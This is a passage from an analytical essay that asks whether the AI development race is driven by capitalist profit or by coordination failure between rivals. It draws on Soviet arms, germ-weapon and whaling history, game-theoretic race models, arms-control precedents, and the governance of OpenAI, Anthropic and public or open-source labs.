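These figures don't estimate the real danger. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computers on capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. Impatience and ignored danger account for only 0.75 of the 8.25 points in a racing lab's hurdle, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. That remainder would also include any other cause of haste, such as a founder's vanity or his conviction that nobody else can be trusted with AGI, and the model would not distinguish it from competition for the prize. Gan acknowledges that the assumed speed largely determines how much of the hurdle he attributes to the contest. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces that speed.

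Gan calls the prize commercial, but in his equations it is a fixed sum that one lab will win, so it need not be profit. Three government ministries that valued military supremacy as highly as the labs value that sum would race at the same speed. The common rule removes only the reward for being early and leaves the prize unchanged. So in the model, a race can end while profit remains, and it can continue without profit if something equally valuable replaces it.

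Investors have little influence in this model because 3 per cent a year is a modest return. If they wanted the 20 per cent in the earlier example of the delayed model, a month's delay would cost a lab 1.67 per cent of its value even without a contest. Three times that is 5, so the contest would have to supply only 3.25 of the 8.25 points if the labs still raced at the assumed speed. The contest's share of the gap between the racing labs' hurdle and the common rule's would fall from 94 per cent to about half. The labs would also choose a laxer common rule, one that left a risk of between 12 and 33 per cent instead of 6, because their owners would not want to wait. The return Gan assumes therefore strongly affects whether the contest or the investors' impatience looks like the main cause.

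Reinvestment, which is central to Marx's account, plays no part. The labs' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do, and their income from customers does not affect their decisions. In reality, a company that had nearly stopped improving its models would struggle to raise money, which would tempt it to break the rule. But if no company could raise money, the slowdown might last longer than planned.

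### Where they really disagree

One substantive disagreement is whether developers without shareholders would still race. In the coordination account, they would if they had something to gain by being first and could not trust each other, which may be true of a ministry or a charity. Nick Couldry defines capitalism broadly enough to include competition between countries, and under that definition the disagreement is again about words.

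They also disagree about whether the prize comes from the technology alone or partly from law. A company can profit from replacing bookkeepers only if the courts protect its ownership of the model and the tax system lets it keep most of the savings. In Gan's baseline the prize is worth three times as much as the rest of a lab's business. If the two were worth the same, and a head start helped as much as before, the labs would use about 8 per cent of their computers for capability research and the risk would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. A common rule that delayed the labs by no more than a year would do only slightly better, at 47 per cent.

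A legislature could slow a commercial race without any agreement among the companies, by taxing the winner's profits or making developers pay for the harm they cause. But if the first to build a superintelligence could dominate everyone else, no government could make the winner pay a tax.

Every lab loses by racing in Gan's baseline, because its expected value is more than three times as high under the common rule. But his model leaves out people who gain from the race. Companies that sell chips and rent computers to all the racers earn more the faster the labs go, and early investors can sell their shares before anything goes wrong. Both groups would lose from a slowdown even if every lab kept its word. Slowing down is then a distributive conflict, a fight over who loses and who gains from a policy, and better ways of checking on rivals would not resolve it. Scholars of climate policy similarly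 debate whether countries fail to act because they distrust each other or because powerful groups within them would lose. Gan's model also leaves out workers and the public.

The answer affects who could stop the race. If the labs are trapped in a race they dislike, they should welcome an inspector who can prove that their rivals have stopped and a government that makes the pact binding. They may need the government anyway, since Gan points out that a common rule raises questions of competition law. If owners and suppliers gain from the race, they will lobby against the pact, and pressure for it will have to come from workers, voters and a government prepared to overrule them. If the trouble is the convictions of a few founders, it might be enough for the founders to change their minds or for their boards to replace them.

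Alexander thinks a government could easily solve the problem of the fish farms, but he adds that officials compete for office. An official who opposes corporate subsidies may lose companies' donations, and then his seat, to a rival who supports the subsidies. Many Marxists also expect the state to favour business, but they would attribute this to the power of those who own the economy. If Alexander is right, stricter rules on campaign money might free officials to regulate AI, whereas these Marxists would expect the owners to find other ways to influence officials for as long as they owned the industry.

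## Races between states without private profit

The Soviet Union had no shareholders, and its government had taken over almost all of the country's industry by the early 1930s. The country still competed with the United States in bombs, missiles and spacecraft in the decades that followed. Writers in the AI safety community often cite this history as an objection when somebody blames capitalism for the AI race. They add that Soviet officials were no more careful with dangerous technology than Western companies were, and mention the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk and the nuclear disaster at Chernobyl.

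The objection is strongest against the claim that nobody would race without private profit. Critics of capitalism can still make the weaker claim that profit makes races faster. A government has to weigh growth and military strength against stability and popular support, whereas a company that expects to save a great deal on wages has fewer reasons to wait. To judge the weaker claim, we need to know why Soviet managers took risks when no investor was pressing them for a return.

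### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later boasted that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages. American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of these missiles, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. By September 1961 satellite photographs had led the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

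The United States continued its build-up after the discovery and deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviets were planning. Fear of a Soviet lead cannot be the whole explanation, because the build-up continued after that fear had faded. The air force wanted the missiles and arms manufacturers wanted the contracts, which largely fits the capitalist account.

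Soviet arms factories had no shareholders, yet they expanded as American ones did. In *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization*, the English historian E. P. Thompson (1980) wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union together had 6,500 large nuclear weapons in 1960 and 14,200 in 1979. He dated the steady Soviet buildup from the mid-1960s and thought it sped up in the 1970s, when relations with the West were comparatively good.

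### A race after the rival had left

Biological weapons are a more direct test of whether fear of a rival drives a race, because one of the rivals dropped out. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention that bans making or stockpiling such weapons but provides for no inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and used it to expand a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

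In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Officials blamed infected meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip of the city downwind of the plant.

Externalities can arise without a market. Nobody earned a profit from the plant, but the accident harmed its neighbours, as it might have if a company had owned the plant. The neighbours could not sue, vote the government out or read about the weapons in a newspaper, so the people in charge probably bore even less of the harm than a company's owners would have.

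Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head and emigrated to the United States in 1992, said he had believed the Americans were also secretly developing biological weapons until he visited their disused facilities in 1991. On his account, the Soviet programme continued partly because nobody in Moscow could verify that the Americans had stopped. Some Soviet planners may also have wanted the advantage a country gains by cheating on a treaty its rival is keeping, even if they were sure the Americans were complying.

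### Whaling to fulfil the plan

Foreign whalers posed no threat to Soviet security, so whaling shows how a state-owned industry behaved without military fear. The Soviet Union signed the international whaling convention in 1946. In *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014), the marine biologists Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them to the International Whaling Commission, which administers the convention. In the Antarctic they killed 48,721 humpbacks and reported 2,710. The humpback population crashed, and whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand closed for lack of whales.

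Soviet economic planners set whaling targets with little regard for how many whales were left. Crews that met or exceeded their target earned a bonus of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary, and managers could easily replace most of those who fell short. One year's catch often became the next year's target. A fleet that caught 1,200 whales against a target of 1,000 might have to catch 1,200 the following year just to meet its target, although fewer whales were left.

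Soviet inspectors sailed with the whaling fleets and recorded what happened. In 1966 the fleet *Dalniy Vostok* caught 6,006 whales, 4,391 of them illegally, and still missed its target. In 1967 Moscow wanted a larger catch of baleen whales for the fiftieth anniversary of the October Revolution. The whalers could not find enough elsewhere, so they killed 126 right whales, a protected species that earlier whalers had almost wiped out. The next year the fleet received two telegrams at once, an order to stop taking undersized whales and a suggestion that it produce 12,000 tonnes more than planned. Captains who tried to obey the rules caught nothing for three days. The ministry then told the inspectors to help the fleet meet its target.

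When Soviet whalers and scientists questioned the illegal catches, their superiors told them that other countries were cheating too, and that if the Soviet fleet spared a whale, another fleet would kill it for the profit of a few capitalists. AI executives make a similar argument about stopping alone. But this excuse does not explain Soviet whaling well, because the planners wanted more whales every year whatever other fleets did.

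Ivashchenko and Clapham describe the Soviet economy as based on production but not on profit as such. In 1982 two historians of whaling calculated that producing whale oil cost the Soviet fleets 2.4 times as much as buying it would have. Ivashchenko and Clapham reject the comparison because it relied on falsified catch figures and foreign prices, and they note that internal reports suggest the big fleets made a surplus until the end of the 1960s. It is therefore uncertain whether the industry lost money, but it clearly did not have to make money to survive.

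Private ownership of whaling fleets did not protect the whales either. Governments with commercial fleets agreed to legal limits that were too high, and Japanese whalers falsified their catches of sperm whales on a smaller scale. Even a company with no competitors could have had reason to exterminate the whales. If a whale population grows by 5 per cent a year and other investments pay 10 per cent, the company earns more by killing every whale and investing the proceeds. Soviet planners produced much the same result by rewarding output. Shareholders create relentless pressure for growth, and bonuses that depend on a rising number can too. A state-owned AI laboratory whose managers had to show higher test scores every year might be no safer than a private one.

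Outside inspectors reduced illegal whaling more than Soviet inspectors had. In 1972 the commission began putting observers on every fleet, a measure Soviet delegates had opposed for years, and the large-scale cheating stopped. *Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) notes that some illegal catches continued. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes how crews hid them. When a catcher boat killed a forbidden whale, its crew radioed the factory ship, where colleagues distracted the observer for the half hour needed to cut it up.

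### Pushed by rivals, or capitalist after all

One left-wing answer to the Soviet objection is that capitalist countries forced the Soviet Union to arm. It was poorer than its rivals, which had troops and bombers near its borders, and spending on missiles left less money for houses and schools. This is a reasonable account of the first Soviet atomic bomb, which followed the American one by four years. It is less convincing about Soviet germ weapons, whose development expanded after the Americans had given theirs up, and it does not explain the whaling. It also largely supports the coordination account, which predicts that a country will arm if it fears a rival, whatever kind of economy the rival has.

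Tony Cliff, the founder of a British socialist group that later became the Socialist Workers Party, went further and argued from 1948 onwards that the Soviet Union was capitalist too. In his view, officials had become a new ruling class by the end of the 1920s, with the state as their company. Cliff's *State Capitalism in Russia* starts from Marx's distinction between a factory, where the owner decides who does what, and the wider economy, where competition settles it. According to International Socialism's *The monetary and the military*, Cliff then argued that the Soviet Union worked like one giant factory internally, but that rivalry with other powers compelled its rulers to keep building up their industry and army. On this view, military competition put the same kind of pressure on the Soviet state as price competition puts on a factory owner.

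Chris Harman, a follower of Cliff, applied this to nuclear weapons in *Marxism and the Missiles* (1980). He argues that a superpower that let its arms programme slow down risked humiliation in the next crisis and the loss of its allies. Each side therefore had to accumulate weapons, and the industry to make them, even if both could see that this would eventually destroy them. He calls the Soviet Union "USSR Ltd".

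Thompson, a leader of the campaign against nuclear missiles in Europe, thought such theories too tidy. "We do not need the profit motive to bring us to extermination," he wrote, though he thought it helped. He compared the Soviet system to a badly run university where the engineering department has too much power, takes most of the research money, attracts the best graduates and fills every committee with its own people. The weapons buildup can continue even if nobody on the committees wants a war. The weapons designers want to test their improvements, the factory managers want long production runs, and each new weapon gives the designers on the other side a reason to ask for more.

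Thompson called the result exterminism, meaning the features of a society that push it towards killing multitudes. Rational interests might have started the arms race, but he believed it had since acquired a momentum of its own. One example was NATO's plan to station cruise missiles in Europe. He maintained that NATO planners had set it in motion before anyone in the West had heard of the SS-20s, though the public understood the plan as a reply to those new Soviet missiles.

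Thompson expected the superpowers to collide within two decades, although he said he would be glad to be proved wrong. Instead, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to scrap the cruise missiles and the SS-20s, and the Cold War ended soon afterwards. The pressure from designers and factories was real, but political leaders could still overrule it. His account of organisations still fits the whaling fleets, and may fit an AI company whose research teams compete for computers.

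### Whether state capitalism saves the profit explanation

Harman argues that each side would lose by slowing down alone, so both continue towards an outcome that neither wants. This is a multipolar trap, so his explanation of why the arms race went on is the coordination account in Marxist vocabulary. His theory escapes the Soviet objection only by dropping private owners, markets and shareholders from its definition of capitalism. Some Marxists object to such a broad definition. Fifth International's *The crisis of Stalinism and the theory of state capitalism* criticizes Cliff for calling Soviet society capitalist merely because capital accumulation took place there, and describes this as an attack on the basic concepts of Marxist economics.

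The theory keeps two claims that the coordination account lacks. One is that the ruling class on each side exploits its own workers to pay for the race, and therefore has something to lose if it ends. The other is that any pact between the rivals would be temporary. During the First World War the German socialist Karl Kautsky argued that the capitalist powers could agree to exploit the colonies together instead of fighting over them. Lenin replied that any such bargain would reflect the balance of power when they signed it. Some countries would then grow faster and demand a larger share, so periods of peace were only "breathing spells" between wars.

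An AI agreement could fail in the same way. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limits while American companies were a year ahead, and China then learned to make chips as good as Nvidia's. Chinese officials would have a reason to renegotiate, even if they had trusted the Americans throughout. A coordination theorist can accept this and would add that an agreement needs rules for revising its limits.

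Under Cliff's definition of capitalism, as under Couldry's broad one, a nationalised AI company with foreign rivals would still have to race. A socialist who uses Cliff's theory to blame the Soviet arms race on capitalism therefore cannot consistently promise that public ownership in one country would end the AI race.

The theory is also hard to falsify. Peter Binns, who wrote in the same tradition, held that war is endemic in all class societies. To test his view, we would need two rival states without ruling classes, and none have existed.

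### What China wants from AI

China is the obvious country to examine in today's race, since its state controls business far more than the American state does. Much American policy depends on guesses about China's aims. Dario Amodei argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow AI development only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows, because a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead would consist of. One country might have the best model while the other had more robots, factories and cheap electricity.

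The clearest sign that somebody in China is racing towards superintelligence came from a company, Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards it in September 2025. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used his plans, which included more than $53 billion of investment, to argue that an American ban would give China an enormous advantage.

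Alibaba had announced the sum as a three-year budget for AI and cloud computing. That is about $18 billion a year, or a fortieth of what Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together plan to spend in 2026. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, although definitions of a data centre vary.

Transformer's reporting showed that the Chinese government's published plans are much more cautious about AGI than Wu is. The analyst Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, thinks Chinese models are behind American ones, "but not by years". He also thinks that if an American company built a superintelligence, Chinese developers could soon follow, as the Soviet Union followed the United States in building the atomic bomb.

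Chinese companies are probably racing, since they compete with one another as well as with Americans. The Chinese government's published plans suggest that it is not racing, at least towards AGI. But Soviet officials signed the biological weapons convention while planning to break it, so a secretive government's published plans are not strong evidence of what it is doing. An AGI project would probably be harder to hide than a germ laboratory, because it would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity.

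China is also a poor test of whether a country would race without private profit, because Alibaba has shareholders and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund.

### The Leuven model of two states

Critics of a ban on superintelligence assume that any country would gain by continuing while its rival stopped. Roussel and colleagues, most of them philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, built a game-theoretic model to examine this assumption. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

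Two states each choose to race or to pause. If a state that races builds superintelligence first, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. This figure is the paper's judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes the risk but slows the state down. Winning safely is worth 1. If the rival wins safely, a state gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (it does not matter who wins) to 1 (the winner takes everything). In a catastrophe, each state loses C, which may be larger than 1. The model also takes into account the size of the leader's lead and the uncertainty about whether the leader will win.

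Suppose W is 1, the states are level and uncertainty is low. If both pause, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time, and its expected payoff is about 0.70 − 0.12C, which is more than 0.5 only if C is below 1.6. But a state that pauses while its rival races wins only 18 per cent of the time, so pausing is the better choice only if C is above 8.9. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

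The paper names four possible outcomes. In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust both may pause or both may race, depending on what each expects of the other. In Subversion the leader pauses while the laggard races, hoping to overtake. The table gives the results of the paper's formulas for two evenly matched states and for a pair in which the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice.

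| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | Level states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

A smaller prize makes a pause easier to sustain. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, level states can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. Aditya Sinha, a columnist for The New Indian Express, points out that American leaders talk as if W were 1. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead.

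Sinha thinks Amodei's position belongs to Subversion, because Amodei assumes that China will not stop and wants export controls to keep it behind. Sinha adds that in the model the laggard stops racing when it takes the danger more seriously, not when it has fewer chips. That is correct, but export controls can also reduce the risk of catastrophe. With C at 2, the laggard in the table's right-hand column has a 38 per cent chance of overtaking a leader that pauses, which makes the risk almost 6 per cent. If the leader's chance of winning rises from 88 to 99 per cent, the laggard is slightly more tempted to race, but the risk falls below 1 per cent.

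The model makes a moratorium look better than it would be in the real world. In the model, one of the states always builds superintelligence eventually, and it does so safely if both pause. The two states together therefore lose nothing by pausing, and a pause resembles slow, careful development more than the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute wants. A real halt might delay new medicines for decades, which governments would count as a loss.

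Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see the danger as greater, but most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024. They cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Trump has since revoked the order, and in September 2026 he called fear of AI a "hoax".

The model has no owners or investors, so it shows that two states could in theory be trapped in a race without any private profit. Like the other race models, it does not explain the size of the prize. It also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although the paper acknowledges that politicians facing an election may make choices that hurt their country in the long run. Chip makers and weapons designers can also push policy in that direction.

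### What arms control achieved

The Cold War powers reached agreements despite their opposed economic systems, which counts against the idea that ownership has to change before a race can slow. The agreements worked best on things each side could check. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. Both sides continued testing underground, which the ban left out and which was much harder to detect.

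The SALT I agreement of 1972 capped the number of missiles, which satellites could count. According to Thompson, American strategists accepted the cap knowing that they could put several warheads on each missile, and by 1975 the Soviets had also put several warheads on missiles. The cap shifted the race from missiles to warheads, which it did not cover. An AI treaty that limited the size of training runs could fail similarly if developers found other ways to make their models more capable.

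The 1987 agreement on cruise missiles and SS-20s went further, abolishing a whole class of weapons and letting each side inspect the other's bases. When Gorbachev signed it, the Soviet economy was still almost entirely state-owned, and private companies still made America's missiles. The collapse of the Soviet Union cannot explain the agreement, which was signed four years earlier. But much of the fall in the world's nuclear stockpile, from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now, came after the collapse, so a follower of Lenin could say that the race slowed because one competitor collapsed.

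AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. Amodei has proposed limiting how fast AI systems can improve their successors, with the SALT limits on missiles as a precedent. Sinha objects that nobody can see this process from outside, because a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions. Unless someone finds a way to tell them apart, a promise to slow down would be less like SALT than like the ban on biological weapons, which Soviet officials broke for almost two decades.

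## Whether nonprofit, state-run and open-source AI developers race

Soviet missile building and whaling show that people can race, and cut corners, without private owners. But both are very different from developing language models, and the AI industry has test cases of its own. OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to consider the public as well as the shareholders. Universities, foundations and governments have trained models too. If private profit drives the race, these developers should behave differently from Google or Meta. To judge whether they do, we need to know who owns each of them, who pays for its computers, and whether it has hurried or skimped on safety because of a rival.

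### OpenAI's promise to stop

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. OpenAI (2025) later told California's attorney general that they had thought a public charity was the best way to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit had no owners, and donations paid for its computers and staff. Musk gave $38 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

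In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Such a promise is still unusual in the industry. OpenAI feared that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The two sides would work out the details at the time, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

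In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this amounts to a promise of low enmity towards any rival that OpenAI trusts. However, OpenAI decides which rivals are safety-conscious, and its founders created it because they distrusted Google. The promise also applies only if OpenAI believes it is behind. If two laboratories with identical charters each think they have a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, and each expects to finish first, neither has to stop competing.

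The same charter makes OpenAI unlikely to admit to being behind. It commits the organisation to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that campaigning for good policy would not be enough. It also states that OpenAI expects to need "substantial resources".

### Raising the money

OpenAI sought those resources in March 2019 by setting up a company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer and supplied the computers. The cap did not remove a start-up's ordinary reasons for growing fast, because very few investments return a hundredfold. It mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, as investors in AGI hoped it would.

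The nonprofit's directors used their power over the company in November 2023 to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Many employees held a financial stake in the company and expected to sell part of it soon. Fortune (2025) reported that the episode shook investors, who realised that a board with a duty to humanity might act against their interest in large returns. The investors told Altman they did not want to be in that position again.

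Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors, later testified that during those days the board had discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. This is the closest OpenAI has come to joining forces with a rival, as its charter envisaged. But the directors considered the merger because they had just dismissed their chief executive, not because Anthropic was about to build AGI.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, and abolished the cap. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors and owns about a quarter of its shares. OpenAI had argued beforehand that the change would let it raise the capital its mission required and give the nonprofit a stake worth more than $100 billion. By the spring of 2026 its lawyers were valuing the stake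 at roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The stake may pay for a great deal of charity, but it also makes the nonprofit richer as the company it supervises grows.

The charter survived the restructuring, at least on paper. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's conversion, lists the promise to stop and assist among the commitments that remain, but not the nonprofit's right to govern AGI once it exists. Gioino (2026) noted in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. This is weaker evidence that OpenAI changed its intentions than it looks, because the mission in the 2018 charter did not include the word either.

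*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, omits this promise, however. Altman wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is vaguer than the charter's promise but also broader, because it applies even if nobody is ahead of OpenAI. Altman also attributed OpenAI's purchases of huge amounts of computing on relatively small revenue to a belief in "universal prosperity", but an executive who simply expected enormous sales would buy just as much.

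There is good evidence that OpenAI has responded to rivals. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in 2023 that OpenAI's executives had launched ChatGPT partly because they feared that other companies would release chatbots first. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for models with dangerous abilities. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may now relax its own requirements, provided that it announces the change and judges that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise meaningfully. This contrasts with OpenAI's promise in its charter to help a safer rival.

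### What the Musk lawsuit has settled

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they had turned a charity to private gain. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted the verdict. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). Under the verdict form, they were to skip that question if they found the claims out of time, according to a Chinese legal commentary, Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). The case therefore did not settle how far a nonprofit laboratory may turn itself into a business.

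Some of Musk's claims are still open. He and xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft restrict competition by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing rivals and by dealing exclusively with each other in technology and computing. OpenAI has filed counterclaims. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about the competition claims, citing the "fierce competition" in AI, and in July she appointed a mediator to help settle the whole dispute. Musk has said he will appeal against the May verdict. As of August, according to the Mondaq commentary, he had not filed the appeal, and the judge had not issued the separate judgment he had requested so that he could appeal at once.

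Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas over the integration of ChatGPT into Apple's iPhone, which they say shut out competitors such as xAI's chatbot Grok. Apple settled in September. The jury trial is set for 15 March 2027 (Infobae, *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk*, 2026).

Musk's complaint has shifted from OpenAI's neglect of its charitable purpose to its unfair treatment of competitors, and if he won on the second point, the race would probably have more entrants. He is also not a disinterested defender of charities. In early 2018 he proposed taking control of OpenAI himself, either through a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into his car company, Tesla. He registered xAI as a benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up that status in 2024, the year he first sued OpenAI. xAI is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX.

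DeepMind's founders also negotiated with Google for years after it bought their company in 2014. They wanted an unusual legal structure that would keep powerful AI out of the control of a single corporation, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

### Anthropic's trust and its shareholders

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and established the company in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees jointly hold a special share. They cannot sell the share or profit from it, but it lets them elect a majority of the company's directors. The seven founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes on certain other matters, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, an account of the documents Anthropic filed before listing its shares.

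The trust's board majority depends on one seat. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors, and the other shareholders elect three more. The founders have most of those shareholders' votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but a board committee that the founders will probably control has to consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

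This arrangement protects the company's mission from outside investors much better than from the founders. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but had to reinstate him because the staff sided with him, and Anthropic's rules already give its founders and staff a similar power. The design makes sense if greedy shareholders cause the race. It would help less if the race comes from founders who are convinced that their own company has to stay ahead, because the trustees would have to restrain those same founders.

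The legal duty to the public is also loose. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* cites experts who think it leaves the company wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, the law professor Stavros Gadinis, gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation can turn down such an offer. Its directors are allowed to sacrifice profit, but its legal status does not specify when they must.

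Anthropic could have released a chatbot before OpenAI did. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research and to avoid hurrying other developers. It began selling Claude in March 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT, and explained that the model was no longer so far ahead of what the public already had. Both decisions fit the coordination account, since Anthropic was careful until a competitor moved. The episode also shows how little a careful company can achieve alone, because OpenAI was rushing during the same period in case somebody else released a chatbot.

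By 2026 Anthropic was much more openly committed to speed. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, Anthropic describes recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators whatever its competitors do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. A company selling shares has to list its risks, so the warning about rivals is not an admission of motive, but Anthropic is racing if it acts on that warning.

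Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, and not to bend to business pressure. He may mean that Anthropic will delay a model that fails its tests. Anthropic could keep that promise while refusing to slow the whole field on its own and building its next model as fast as it can.

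The listing raised $81.3 billion. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) adds that Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private sale of shares involving Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon. All six sell chips or cloud computing, so they have reason to want Anthropic to keep buying computing power as well as to want its shares to rise.

Anthropic is less dependent on its next funding round than the capitalist account implies. It had $131 billion even before the listing, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year, so it could afford to delay a model. A long slowdown would be harder because it has committed to about $800 billion of computing, which is almost twelve years of revenue at the rate of its third-quarter sales.

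### Public and open projects

Outside the large companies, the pressure to repay investors is much weaker or absent.

| Developer | Who runs it | Who pays for its computing | Response to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland | Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | The Swiss state | No known haste |
| Ai2, Seattle | A nonprofit that Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen started | Allen's fortune, with US government and Nvidia grants | No known haste |
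| EleutherAI | Volunteers at first, later a nonprofit institute | Google and the cloud company CoreWeave, which lent computers | Tried to match GPT-3, then turned to studying how models work |
| BigScience | More than 1,000 researchers, whom Hugging Face coordinated | The French state | Matched GPT-3's size in 2022, then disbanded |
| Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | The government | The government | Advertised its Falcon models' place in public rankings |
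| Beijing Academy of AI | A nonprofit with state backing | The state and partner companies | Announced a model ten times the size of GPT-3 in 2021 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, who also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer | High-Flyer, at least at first | Cut its prices in 2024 and set off a price war in China |

All of these developers have published models, but some models are more open. A model has open weights if anyone can download the numbers that training produced, and so run or adapt the model without the developer's help. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter standard for open-source AI. The developer must also publish its code, describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a similar system, and let people use the model for any purpose. Ai2 and the Apertus team publish almost everything.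 DeepSeek publishes weights and detailed papers on its methods, but not its training data. BigScience published its code and much of its data, but its licence forbids harmful uses, so its model does not meet the definition.

A competitor who downloads a model's weights catches up with that model for free, but may not know how to train a better one. Gan's finding that open source would slow laboratories to a common pace depends on their sharing discoveries at once, so open weights alone would not have that effect. Open weights also make a halt harder to enforce, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

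The Swiss and American nonprofits seem the least hurried. The Apertus team left out data from websites whose owners did not want AI developers to use it, including pages collected years earlier. A developer trying to win would be reluctant to give up useful data. However, the largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), fewer than half as many as GPT-3 had in 2020. The team could take its time partly because it was not close to the frontier.

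State ownership has not had a consistent effect. The Beijing Academy announced its giant model as a record, but the model used only a fraction of its parameters at a time, which made the comparison with GPT-3 flattering. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, also state-backed, helped write a framework for managing severe AI risks in 2025. Neither leads Chinese AI today. Some of the people and money behind state AI projects went to private companies. Tang Jie, who directed the Beijing project, had co-founded the company now known as Z.ai. Abu Dhabi built its own Falcon models, but its state investment company MGX also bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI.

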